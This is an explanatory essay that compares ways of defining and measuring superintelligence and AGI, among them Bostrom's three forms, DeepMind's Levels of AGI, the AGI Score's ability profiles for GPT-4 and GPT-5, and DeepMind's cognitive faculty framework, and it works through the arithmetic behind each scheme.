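Suppose an ordinary accountant's brain were copied onto a computer and run a million times faster. Bostrom says that a mind at this speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, and the arithmetic is right: 1,000 years is about 8.8 million hours, which the copy would get through in 8.8 hours. Whether the copy is a speed superintelligence depends on what "a human intellect" means in his definition. It easily qualifies if the phrase means any ordinary intellect, but it may not if the phrase covers everything that some human can do, because it might never think of what Newton thought of. Bostrom's general definition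 of superintelligence favours the stricter reading because it makes the comparison with the best human minds, but his definition of speed superintelligence doesn't mention them.

Bostrom notes that an emulation may inherit the memory limits of the person it copies. Someone running a million times faster than a human could then read a whole library but forget the first books before reaching the last. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity stayed the same would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and 3,000 years of her time would pass in about 26 hours. She might therefore need a better memory to make use of her time, which would make her more than a faster human. She would also experience each second of a laboratory experiment as eleven and a half days.

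Together, the world's scientists can solve problems that no individual can. Glen Weyl, who sees superintelligence in existing corporations and democracies, would presumably count the scientists too. Bostrom would not, because they are part of the current standard that a collective superintelligence has to exceed. The answer also depends on which period sets the standard. Bostrom says that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and that because of this growth alone, present-day humanity could be approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

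It is also uncertain how much a larger community would add. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. If that is right, total output hardly changed, and MegaEarth's 700,000 Einsteins might achieve little more than our few. He had not put the data online, so his figure is uncertain. Another participant, who worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had already been done and each new one was harder. On that view, extra scientists do help, but later discoveries take more work, so MegaEarth would progress much faster than we do at first and might slow down later.

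The remaining case is a mind that grasps something no human can. One such insight would not be enough for quality superintelligence. Bats interpret sonar better than any person, but Bostrom counts this as superhuman performance only in a narrow domain. A broader ability would be hard to confirm, because examiners can't set questions about ideas that none of them understands. They could test some results, for example by running a proof through a checking program. But Bostrom expects the problems that only a quality superintelligence could solve to have no independently verifiable steps, so such checks would help least there.

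Someone might also doubt that quality differs from speed at all. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, part of the same discussion, points out that a person can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, very slowly. A fast enough person could then reproduce whatever a cleverer program does, but even a very fast person would need a long time. Suppose the cleverer mind performs 10^15 operations a second and the accountant, at normal speed, performs one. At a million times that speed, she would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years of outside time, to reproduce one second of its thought. Someone would also have to give her the program, and she might not understand what she was working out. Bostrom's claim that such problems are out of reach "for all practical purposes" therefore survives the objection. Vinge's comparison with a dog holds up less well, because a dog can't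 follow written instructions, and people may already have the ability that lets extra time make up for a lack of insight.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after developing new technology. He claims that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, since each could in time create the others. A fast mind could spend thousands of subjective years on AI research and design a smarter one. A smarter mind could design faster hardware or make copies of itself. The people of MegaEarth could improve their communications until they formed a single mind. Bostrom thinks present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if we can eventually build some form of superintelligence, but he expects any of the three forms to build the others sooner than we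 could.

The claim depends on whether ordinary human thinking, given enough time, can produce a better kind of thinking. If people would do this in 500 years, a team that thinks a thousand times as fast might do it in six months, plus any time spent waiting for experiments. If people would never do it, the faster team might not either. The claim also doesn't help rank minds, because putting MegaEarth and us in the same class ignores most of the differences people want to compare.

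Bostrom thinks that speed, collective and quality superintelligence may have no definite order by direct reach, meaning the problems each could solve itself. Other things being equal, he thinks speed is better suited to sequential work, and a collective to work that divides into parts or needs many perspectives. He calls quality the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the others can't. For example, a genius working alone can write *In Search of Lost Time*, but he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce its equal.

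*Superintelligence 5* argues for ranking speed above numbers. One fast mind has no colleagues to consult, so it should do at least as well as a comparable group, even on work that can be divided. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. The notes include an exception for groups whose members have different knowledge, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. The botanists in a thousand valleys are another exception. The three forms of superintelligence can therefore be only partially ordered, like minds A and B.

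### How wide the human range is

An AI that reaches the level of an average person still has to pass the best person before it counts as AI+. Bostrom quotes an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that this might take only a month or so. Yudkowsky says that the "village idiot" and Einstein are nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of all possible minds, though people think of them as opposite ends of the intelligence scale. An AI rising steadily past the mouse and the chimpanzee would look dumb, because it couldn't speak fluently or write a scientific paper. It would then cross the small human range and seem to leap suddenly.

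The argument has three premises:

1. People differ from one another much less than possible minds do. The achievements of humans and other apes differ hugely, though Bostrom attributes this to minor changes in brain volume and wiring.
2. The possible range extends far above the best human. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of 2014 ran at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels at 300 million.
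3. Progress does not slow down much around human level.

Chalmers considers the reply that human intelligence may be at or near a limit, which would count against the second premise, but finds it implausible. The first premise needs a scale with meaningful distances, and whether it holds depends on which scale we choose. On a percentile scale, for example, the human range takes up the whole scale.

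The third premise is the most doubtful, because a short distance can take a long time to cross. Bostrom sets out the relation as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low at human level. Developers could buy more computers. Programmers might also find one missing insight that takes an AI from below human level to far above it. He also imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, and so masters the Library of Congress in a few weeks. This last reason applies only if the AI reaches human level before it has absorbed the library. Developers train today's language models on enormous amounts of human writing from the start, so these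 models already have much of that gain.

Games offer a way to check how quickly AI has crossed the human range. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated the time for several tasks:

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 21 |
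| Classifying images in the ImageNet collection | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

These times range from 3 years to about 50, and none is close to a month. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) also covers the years before and after the crossing. Programs reached beginner level less than ten years after the first attempt in 1951, became superhuman in 1994 and achieved perfect play in 2007. Crossing the human range therefore took about two thirds of the time from the first attempt to perfect play, so the gap between beginner and superhuman play was far from tiny.

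Progress can still look like a leap if it is measured from a late starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes how Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating a world champion in six months. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates beginner-level play to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017, so most of the crossing happened while the programs were still losing to professionals.

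The comparison is rough. The StarCraft figure stops at high professional level and the ImageNet figure at a trained person, rather than at the best human. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, found that people test programs only against experts on some tasks, which makes it hard to tell when a program passed the weakest humans. The estimates in the table date from 2020, so they leave out recent language models.

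The slow crossings of the human range were all in single tasks, and human programmers made the improvements throughout. These crossings count strongly against the idea that similar brains must have nearly equal abilities, since a beginner and a chess champion have much the same kind of brain and programs took half a century to get from one level to the other. They are weaker evidence about an AI that could do its own AI research, because in Bostrom's formula its optimization power (the effort going into improving it) would grow as it improved. Even then, it would cross the range quickly only if recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) did not grow just as fast.

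## Levels set by the share of people a machine outperforms

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom mostly wanted to describe machines that surpass the best human. "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues published in November 2023, also ranks machines below that level. It has six levels of performance, most of them defined by the share of people a system outperforms, and puts narrow and general systems in separate columns.

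| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems, with examples | General systems, as rated in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early program that obeyed typed commands about toy blocks | The chatbots ChatGPT and Bard |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
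| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Unlike a narrow system such as Stockfish, a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks (managing one's own thinking), such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system's full rating combines its performance level with whether it is narrow or general, as in "Expert Narrow AI". Morris and colleagues call a general system at Level 5 artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

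Early versions of the paper called Level 4 "Virtuoso", but the authors have since renamed it "Exceptional". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which already used the new name, plans safety measures for general systems at this level, which is set at the 99th percentile.

### The comparison with skilled adults

From Level 2 upward, systems are compared with skilled adults, which makes "Competent" much harder to reach than it sounds. In the imaginary town with few chess players, a Competent chess program has to match the woman at the 97.5th percentile of all adults. A Competent general system has to do something similar in law, programming, Portuguese and most other fields, which no single person can do. Its breadth would be closer to that of a group of average professionals from different fields than to that of an average adult.

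*From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Competent AGI. The paper overlooks that the two match only if "median human" means the median among people with the skill. If the median adult can't play chess, a program could equal that adult without knowing the rules.

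Morris and colleagues seem to relax the rule when they rate DALL-E 2. They estimate that it is Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, and the rule requires an Expert system to do at least as well as nine in ten of those who can.

The rule also breaks down when few people have a skill. Suppose only fifty people can read a certain ancient script. A program that reads it better than 49 of them is at the 98th percentile, which makes it Expert. If it outperforms all fifty, it moves straight to Superhuman, because no share between 98 and 100 percent is possible.

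### The six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.
4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to use.
5. Test realistic tasks that people value, which the paper calls ecological validity.
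6. Describe the path to AGI and not just its endpoint.

The table's structure comes from the second and sixth principles. The second measures generality and performance separately, which gives the table its rows and columns. The sixth describes the path to AGI, which gives the table several levels where other definitions have one threshold. Morris and colleagues say the other four principles concern measurement. Leaving out physical tasks probably affects actual ratings the most, since a chatbot isn't rated lower for being unable to do them.

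The table departs from the first principle at Level 0. Calculator software does long division better than any human and would be Superhuman Narrow AI if ranked on performance alone. The table instead places it at Level 0 because the way it works doesn't count as AI, so Level 0 isn't really the bottom of the performance scale.

The fourth principle, counting potential, can also support a higher rating than the fifth, testing under realistic conditions. Morris and colleagues say that DALL-E 2 is Expert in theory but may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write instructions that get the best out of it.

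Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction, has a separate scale, also with six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and a fully autonomous agent. Higher performance makes more autonomy possible, but people may still prefer less. A driving school, for instance, would want a car with no automation even if good self-driving cars existed. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or ASI. Partial autonomy has come well before that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents that complete various software engineering tasks with limited human oversight.

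### How many tasks are enough

A general system rarely performs equally well at everything, so its level depends on how many tasks have to reach the cut-off. Suppose a system attempts ten tasks and scores at these percentiles among skilled adults:

99, 99, 95, 92, 80, 70, 60, 55, 30, 10

Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks and reaches at least the 50th percentile on eight of them, the 90th on four and the 99th on two. If a system must reach a level's cut-off on eight tasks to earn that level, this one is Competent, but if it must do so on nine, it is only Emerging. In general, if a system must reach the cut-off on k tasks, its kth-best score determines its level.

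| Tasks that must reach the cut-off | Score that decides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 30 or 10 | Emerging |
| 5 to 8 | 80, 70, 60 or 55 | Competent |
| 3 or 4 | 95 or 92 | Expert |
| 1 or 2 | 99 | Exceptional |

Morris and colleagues do not set the fraction of tasks required, but they think it will be "a very high percentage" and probably not 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They mention 90 per cent only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set. Elsewhere they say that a system that passes "the majority" of a suitable benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. The imaginary system is Competent by the majority rule but Emerging by the 90 per cent rule.

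A high threshold also favors systems that perform evenly across tasks. A second system that scores at the 50th percentile on all ten tasks is Competent under either rule. If a system must pass nine tasks, the second system ranks above the first, even though the first scores higher on eight of the ten.

A system's level depends on the list of tasks as much as on the fraction it must pass. Suppose the first system's worst task is solving spatial puzzles, and the testers count puzzles on paper and puzzles with solid objects separately. If it does badly at both, it passes eight tasks out of eleven, or 73 per cent, and no longer meets an 80 per cent rule. If the testers had instead split one of its best tasks and it passed both halves, it would pass nine out of eleven, or 82 per cent. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This would make it harder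 for developers to train for the test, but a system's level could fall without any change in the system.

Some tasks might also be compulsory. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, but leave open whether a system must pass such metacognitive tasks to reach a given level. If the imaginary system's score of 10 was for learning a new skill, it might not count as general, however many other tasks it passed. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools.

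*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several ways of defining AGI, rates the scheme highly for treating generality and autonomy explicitly. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Those decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems that the scheme would rate. The imaginary system shows how much room the scheme leaves for bias, although DeepMind's role is not evidence of any.

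### Ratings from 2023 to 2026

The best general systems did not move up a level soon after the September 2023 ratings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that systems of about 2024 were still Emerging, according to Morris and colleagues. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that even the 2025 update of Morris and colleagues' paper rates general systems no higher than Emerging. He adds that current systems are already superhuman at reading text and recalling information, and know more languages than any human.

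In February 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AGI was still five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). One of the company's models had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but such models still made mistakes on elementary mathematics questions. Hassabis called this "jagged intelligence". Genewein and colleagues, who include two of the Levels paper's authors, say that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI.

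After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that we had entered the age of AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote the Levels paper, replied that this was premature. His reply appears in 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires an AI to be able to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

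This is partly a disagreement about words. 凤凰网 reports that DeepMind's current definition requires all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which is stricter than requiring the performance of a median skilled adult on most tasks. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, uses the level name "competent" for a weaker kind of AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues would probably classify such a system as narrow.

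The paper proposes no benchmark, so none of these ratings comes from a test built for the scheme, and the best available evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose systems match or exceed experts on a wide range of benchmarks, but that their abilities vary so much between tasks that a single metric can hardly capture them. It also warns that many tests are outdated or contain questions from the models' training data. The strongest systems of 2026 probably reach the level of the median skilled adult on most text-only tasks. It is much less clear whether they do so on nine in ten cognitive tasks.

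Learning may be the harder requirement. Hassabis complained that developers release models "kind of frozen", so they don't keep learning from experience as people do. If Competent AGI requires lasting learning, a system could pass nearly every other task and still not qualify. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes the levels as a first step and focuses instead on separate mental abilities.

### Better than everyone

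Levels 2 to 4 depend on the share of the reference group that a machine outperforms, but Level 5 depends on the group's best member. If a child prodigy learned to predict protein shapes better than AlphaFold, AlphaFold would drop from Superhuman to Exceptional, even though it would work as before and its percentile would barely change.

This also makes Level 5 harder to establish by testing. Suppose 1 per cent of skilled adults could beat a system. The chance that a random sample of 300 would contain none of them is

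0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

If a system beats everyone in a random sample of 300 people, testers can be fairly confident that it has reached the 99th percentile. But they can't be confident that it would beat everyone. If one person in a million could outdo it, testers would need to sample about three million people to be as confident of finding one. Chess avoids this problem because competitions identify the best players, but skills such as writing tactful letters or diagnosing faulty boilers rarely have championships.

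Morris and colleagues also expect that a Level 5 system may do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, predicting events from huge amounts of data and communicating with animals. They reason that a system with such an ability outperforms all humans by definition.

A machine that understood whale calls would outperform all humans, but that ranking would reveal little about how well it understood them. No adults have the skill, so a reference group of skilled adults is empty and there is no percentile to calculate. If the group is all humans instead, each with a score of zero, any success at all is rated Superhuman. A machine that understood one whale call in a hundred would get the same rating as one that understood ninety. Telling them apart would require a fixed standard, such as how often each machine correctly predicts what the whales do next.

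Tasks that no human can do could also distort the rating of a general system. Suppose a system outperforms everyone on seven of ten human tasks but is worse than the best people at law, medicine and teaching. It passes 70 per cent of the tasks at Level 5. If the testers add twenty tasks that no human can do, and the system has some success at each, it passes 27 out of 30, or 90 per cent. It might then count as ASI, though the best lawyers, doctors and teachers still outperform it. A benchmark could avoid this by requiring the system to reach the cut-off on the human tasks alone.

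Genewein and colleagues reserve "ASI" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts, not just every individual, on virtually all tasks. At a minimum, the system must do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That group is many times the size of the thousand bright people in Hall's picture of an epihuman AI. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, they could in principle match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem.

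Genewein and colleagues consider replacing the human baseline with a test of whether adding a large group of people to a system changes what it can do. This test might be even stricter, because people using a powerful AI as a tool may improve on its work long after it has outperformed each of them individually. An AI that outperformed every individual scientist would reach Level 5, but it would fail this test if scientists could still correct its experiments.

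### From sub-human to optimal

For single tasks, people who track AI progress often use a simpler set of classes:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sub-human | Worse than most people |
| Par-human | Similar to most people |
| High-human | Better than most people |
| Super-human | Better than everyone |
| Optimal | No better performance is possible |

These classes are easier to apply than the six levels because they don't require exact percentiles, but they are much coarser. With skilled adults as the reference group, "high-human" covers nearly everything from Competent to Exceptional. If the reference group is all adults, the class starts much lower. A chess program that made random legal moves would do better than most adults in the imaginary town, because they don't know how the pieces move.

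"Optimal" is a different kind of category because it is criterion-referenced, meaning that its standard is fixed at the best result the task allows. If people got better at a task through better teaching, drugs or implants, a super-human program might no longer count as super-human, but an optimal program would still be optimal.

So "optimal" is not just the next level above "super-human". A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is optimal but not super-human, because many people do too. Stockfish is super-human at chess, but nobody has shown that its play is optimal. A draughts program that follows the known perfect play is both optimal and super-human, since no human can match it reliably.

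Level 5 requires a machine to outperform 100 per cent of humans, which is impossible at a task that some humans already do perfectly. No noughts-and-crosses program could therefore be Superhuman Narrow AI. The same is true of copying out a telephone number or spelling common words, unless speed counts. If a general benchmark contained enough tasks like these, even an ASI could not reach Level 5 on it.

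An optimal program may not get the best results against people. In 2015 researchers came so close to solving a two-player form of poker that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to tell their strategy from a perfect one. Perfect play here means not losing in the long run against any opponent, rather than winning as much as possible from one who makes mistakes. A program that adapted to a weak player's habits could win more money from her than the optimal one would, though a clever opponent might then exploit that program.

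For many tasks, "optimal" has no agreed meaning. The rules of draughts determine which results are possible, so researchers can prove that a player could not have done better. No such rules exist for an essay or a piece of legal advice, and readers usually judge an essay by comparing it with what other people have written.

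## Scores for separate mental abilities

Two AI systems can be at the same level in the DeepMind scheme even if one can't remember yesterday's conversation and the other can't read a graph. An ability profile shows this difference by scoring each mental ability separately. The AGI Score takes its list of abilities from a theory of human intelligence. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework compares a system with a sample of people on each of ten abilities, and the OECD's AI Capability Indicators describe five levels for each of nine abilities.

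### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which it calls the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. For example, if people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on a general-knowledge test, but are no quicker than others at matching shapes, the first two tests probably use an ability that the shape test doesn't.

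CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version as having more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad abilities in the middle and a single general factor at the top. The broad abilities include reasoning about unfamiliar problems, short-term memory and reaction speed, but also smell, touch and control of movement.

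McGrew co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others. The paper's test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. It leaves out touch and movement because it is meant to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

| Ability (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
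| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and limited flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
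| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or for judging music. It also failed the adaptation test, in which the player must work out a rule for sorting cards when told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-4 lost a point because it could not reliably work with the letters inside words, such as finding the missing letter in "do_r".

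Hendrycks and colleagues have people grade systems by hand on specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. They usually treat a good result on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, so testers can switch questions when better ones appear. Two graders may therefore reach different totals, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

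A score of 100 per cent is also harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, which takes more than a college degree. A blind lawyer would lose all ten points for visual processing and some of those for working memory, so a total below 100 per cent does not show that a mind lacks general intelligence in the everyday sense.

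The equal weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-5 averages 90 per cent of the available marks on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and 35 per cent on the other six abilities. If those four counted for 80 per cent of the total instead of 40, GPT-5 would score 79 per cent.

### The zero for long-term memory storage

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term storage, the ability to keep something new and have it available later. For example, a tester might introduce the system to someone on Monday and ask for her name on Tuesday. Four of the ten points are for such associations, three for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three for exact recall. GPT-4 also got none of them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since the system has to learn its situation again in every interaction. Within a conversation, a language model can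 still use any text in its context window, the text it takes in at once, but *A Definition of AGI* treats this as working memory.

A long context window can hide a model's weak long-term memory. If a programmer gives the model an entire codebase at the start of every session, it will appear to know the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness. They object that it takes a lot of computation and does not extend to work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a part to the model that keeps adjusting as it learns.

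Search engines can also hide a model's poor retrieval from memory. GPT-5 got four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently from memory but none of the four for avoiding invented facts. One test question is what Napoleon's key strategy was in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign. A model that looks this up may answer correctly without being any better at recalling what it learned in training.

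These results cover GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025. No scores for 2026 models seem to exist. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* relies on the same published scores. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the best current systems.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it concludes that a definition based on task performance would support the claim but the AGI Score would not. The results differ mostly because a system can outperform an educated adult on many tasks and still have no lasting memory.

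### Whether strengths can make up for a missing ability

GPT-5's total of 57 per cent is the arithmetic mean of its ten scores, each out of 100. This kind of average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so ten extra marks in mathematics count as much as the first ten in memory. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, does not allow this. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

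Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every area. He uses a family of averages that includes both means. If there are n scores, s₁ to sₙ, the average with exponent p is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18. If both scores were 50, all three would be 50.

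Fourati calculates this average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results, so the score does not depend on a single choice of exponent.

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over the whole range | 7 | 24 |

Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one more than Hendrycks and colleagues give. His geometric mean of 16 is further off, since it should be zero when one of the scores is zero. He replaces any zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down, and the result depends on which number he uses. With the scores that add up to 57, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15, and using a number a hundred times smaller gives about 10.

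Small decisions by the graders would matter even more. If a grader gave GPT-5 one of the ten points for memory storage, perhaps because its software can save a few facts about a user, its arithmetic total would rise from 57 to 58, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49. Changing the list of abilities can have a similar effect. McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If the AGI Score did the same, GPT-5 would have 20 per cent for long-term memory and no zeros, with an arithmetic mean of 61 and a geometric mean of about 54. Separating the two is reasonable, since a mind can fail to store new things and still recall what it already knows, but a measure that depends this heavily on the separation is fragile.

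Fourati's measure also produces some odd rankings. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 but scores less than 40 on his measure. A system that scores 40 on every ability gets 40 either way, so his measure ranks it higher. That may be the right order for a job that requires learning along the way, but someone who wants a legal document translated this afternoon would prefer the system with nine perfect scores.

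As support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models, and because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzle makers chose to make them.

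Hendrycks and colleagues already accept the main criticism. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. The profile is more useful than either overall score, 57 or 24, because it shows that GPT-5 is excellent at mathematics but scores zero for memory storage.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

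*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has no total at all. It divides cognition into ten faculties, drawing on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as on intelligence tests. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in information from the surroundings
- **Generation:** producing text, speech and actions
- **Attention:** concentrating on what matters
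- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties. The list overlaps with CHC theory but gives much more space to managing one's own thinking. It leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. It places mathematics under knowledge and problem solving instead of listing it as a separate ability.

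The proposed evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, and an independent party should check them. The questions should be private, so that developers cannot train a system on the answers.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.
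3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues set the educational minimum because many practical tasks use knowledge and skills that people develop fully only as adults, often through schooling. Their second stage provides the comparison with people that they find missing from earlier work, including *A Definition of AGI*. A tester who follows all three stages can report, for example, that a system outperforms 70 per cent of educated adults at reasoning, whereas GPT-5's score of 7 out of 10 does not show what share of people it outperforms.

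The paper describes three imaginary profiles. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from this profile. Their illustration of it shows an even stronger system, which beats the best person in the sample on each faculty.

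The middle profile is less impressive than Burnell and colleagues suggest when they say that it matches the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty taken alone, but a person who is worse than the system at reasoning may be better at social cognition. Suppose the system is just above the median on all ten faculties and the faculties are unrelated. The chance that someone is below the median on all ten is then 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so nearly everyone would beat the system at something. People who are good at one thing are often good at others, which raises the share of people who are below the median on all ten, but that share would reach half only if everyone below the median on one faculty were also below it on the other nine.

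The profile at the 99th percentile does support its description. On each faculty, at most 1 per cent of the sample outperforms the system. Even if these were different people for each faculty, at most 10 per cent of the sample would outperform it on any of the ten, so the system matches or outperforms at least 90 per cent of the sample on all ten.

The framework still requires judgements about weights, but within each faculty, where the results of several memory tasks, for example, must be combined into one score. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They also ask testers to report the uncertainty, partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

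### The contest to build the tests

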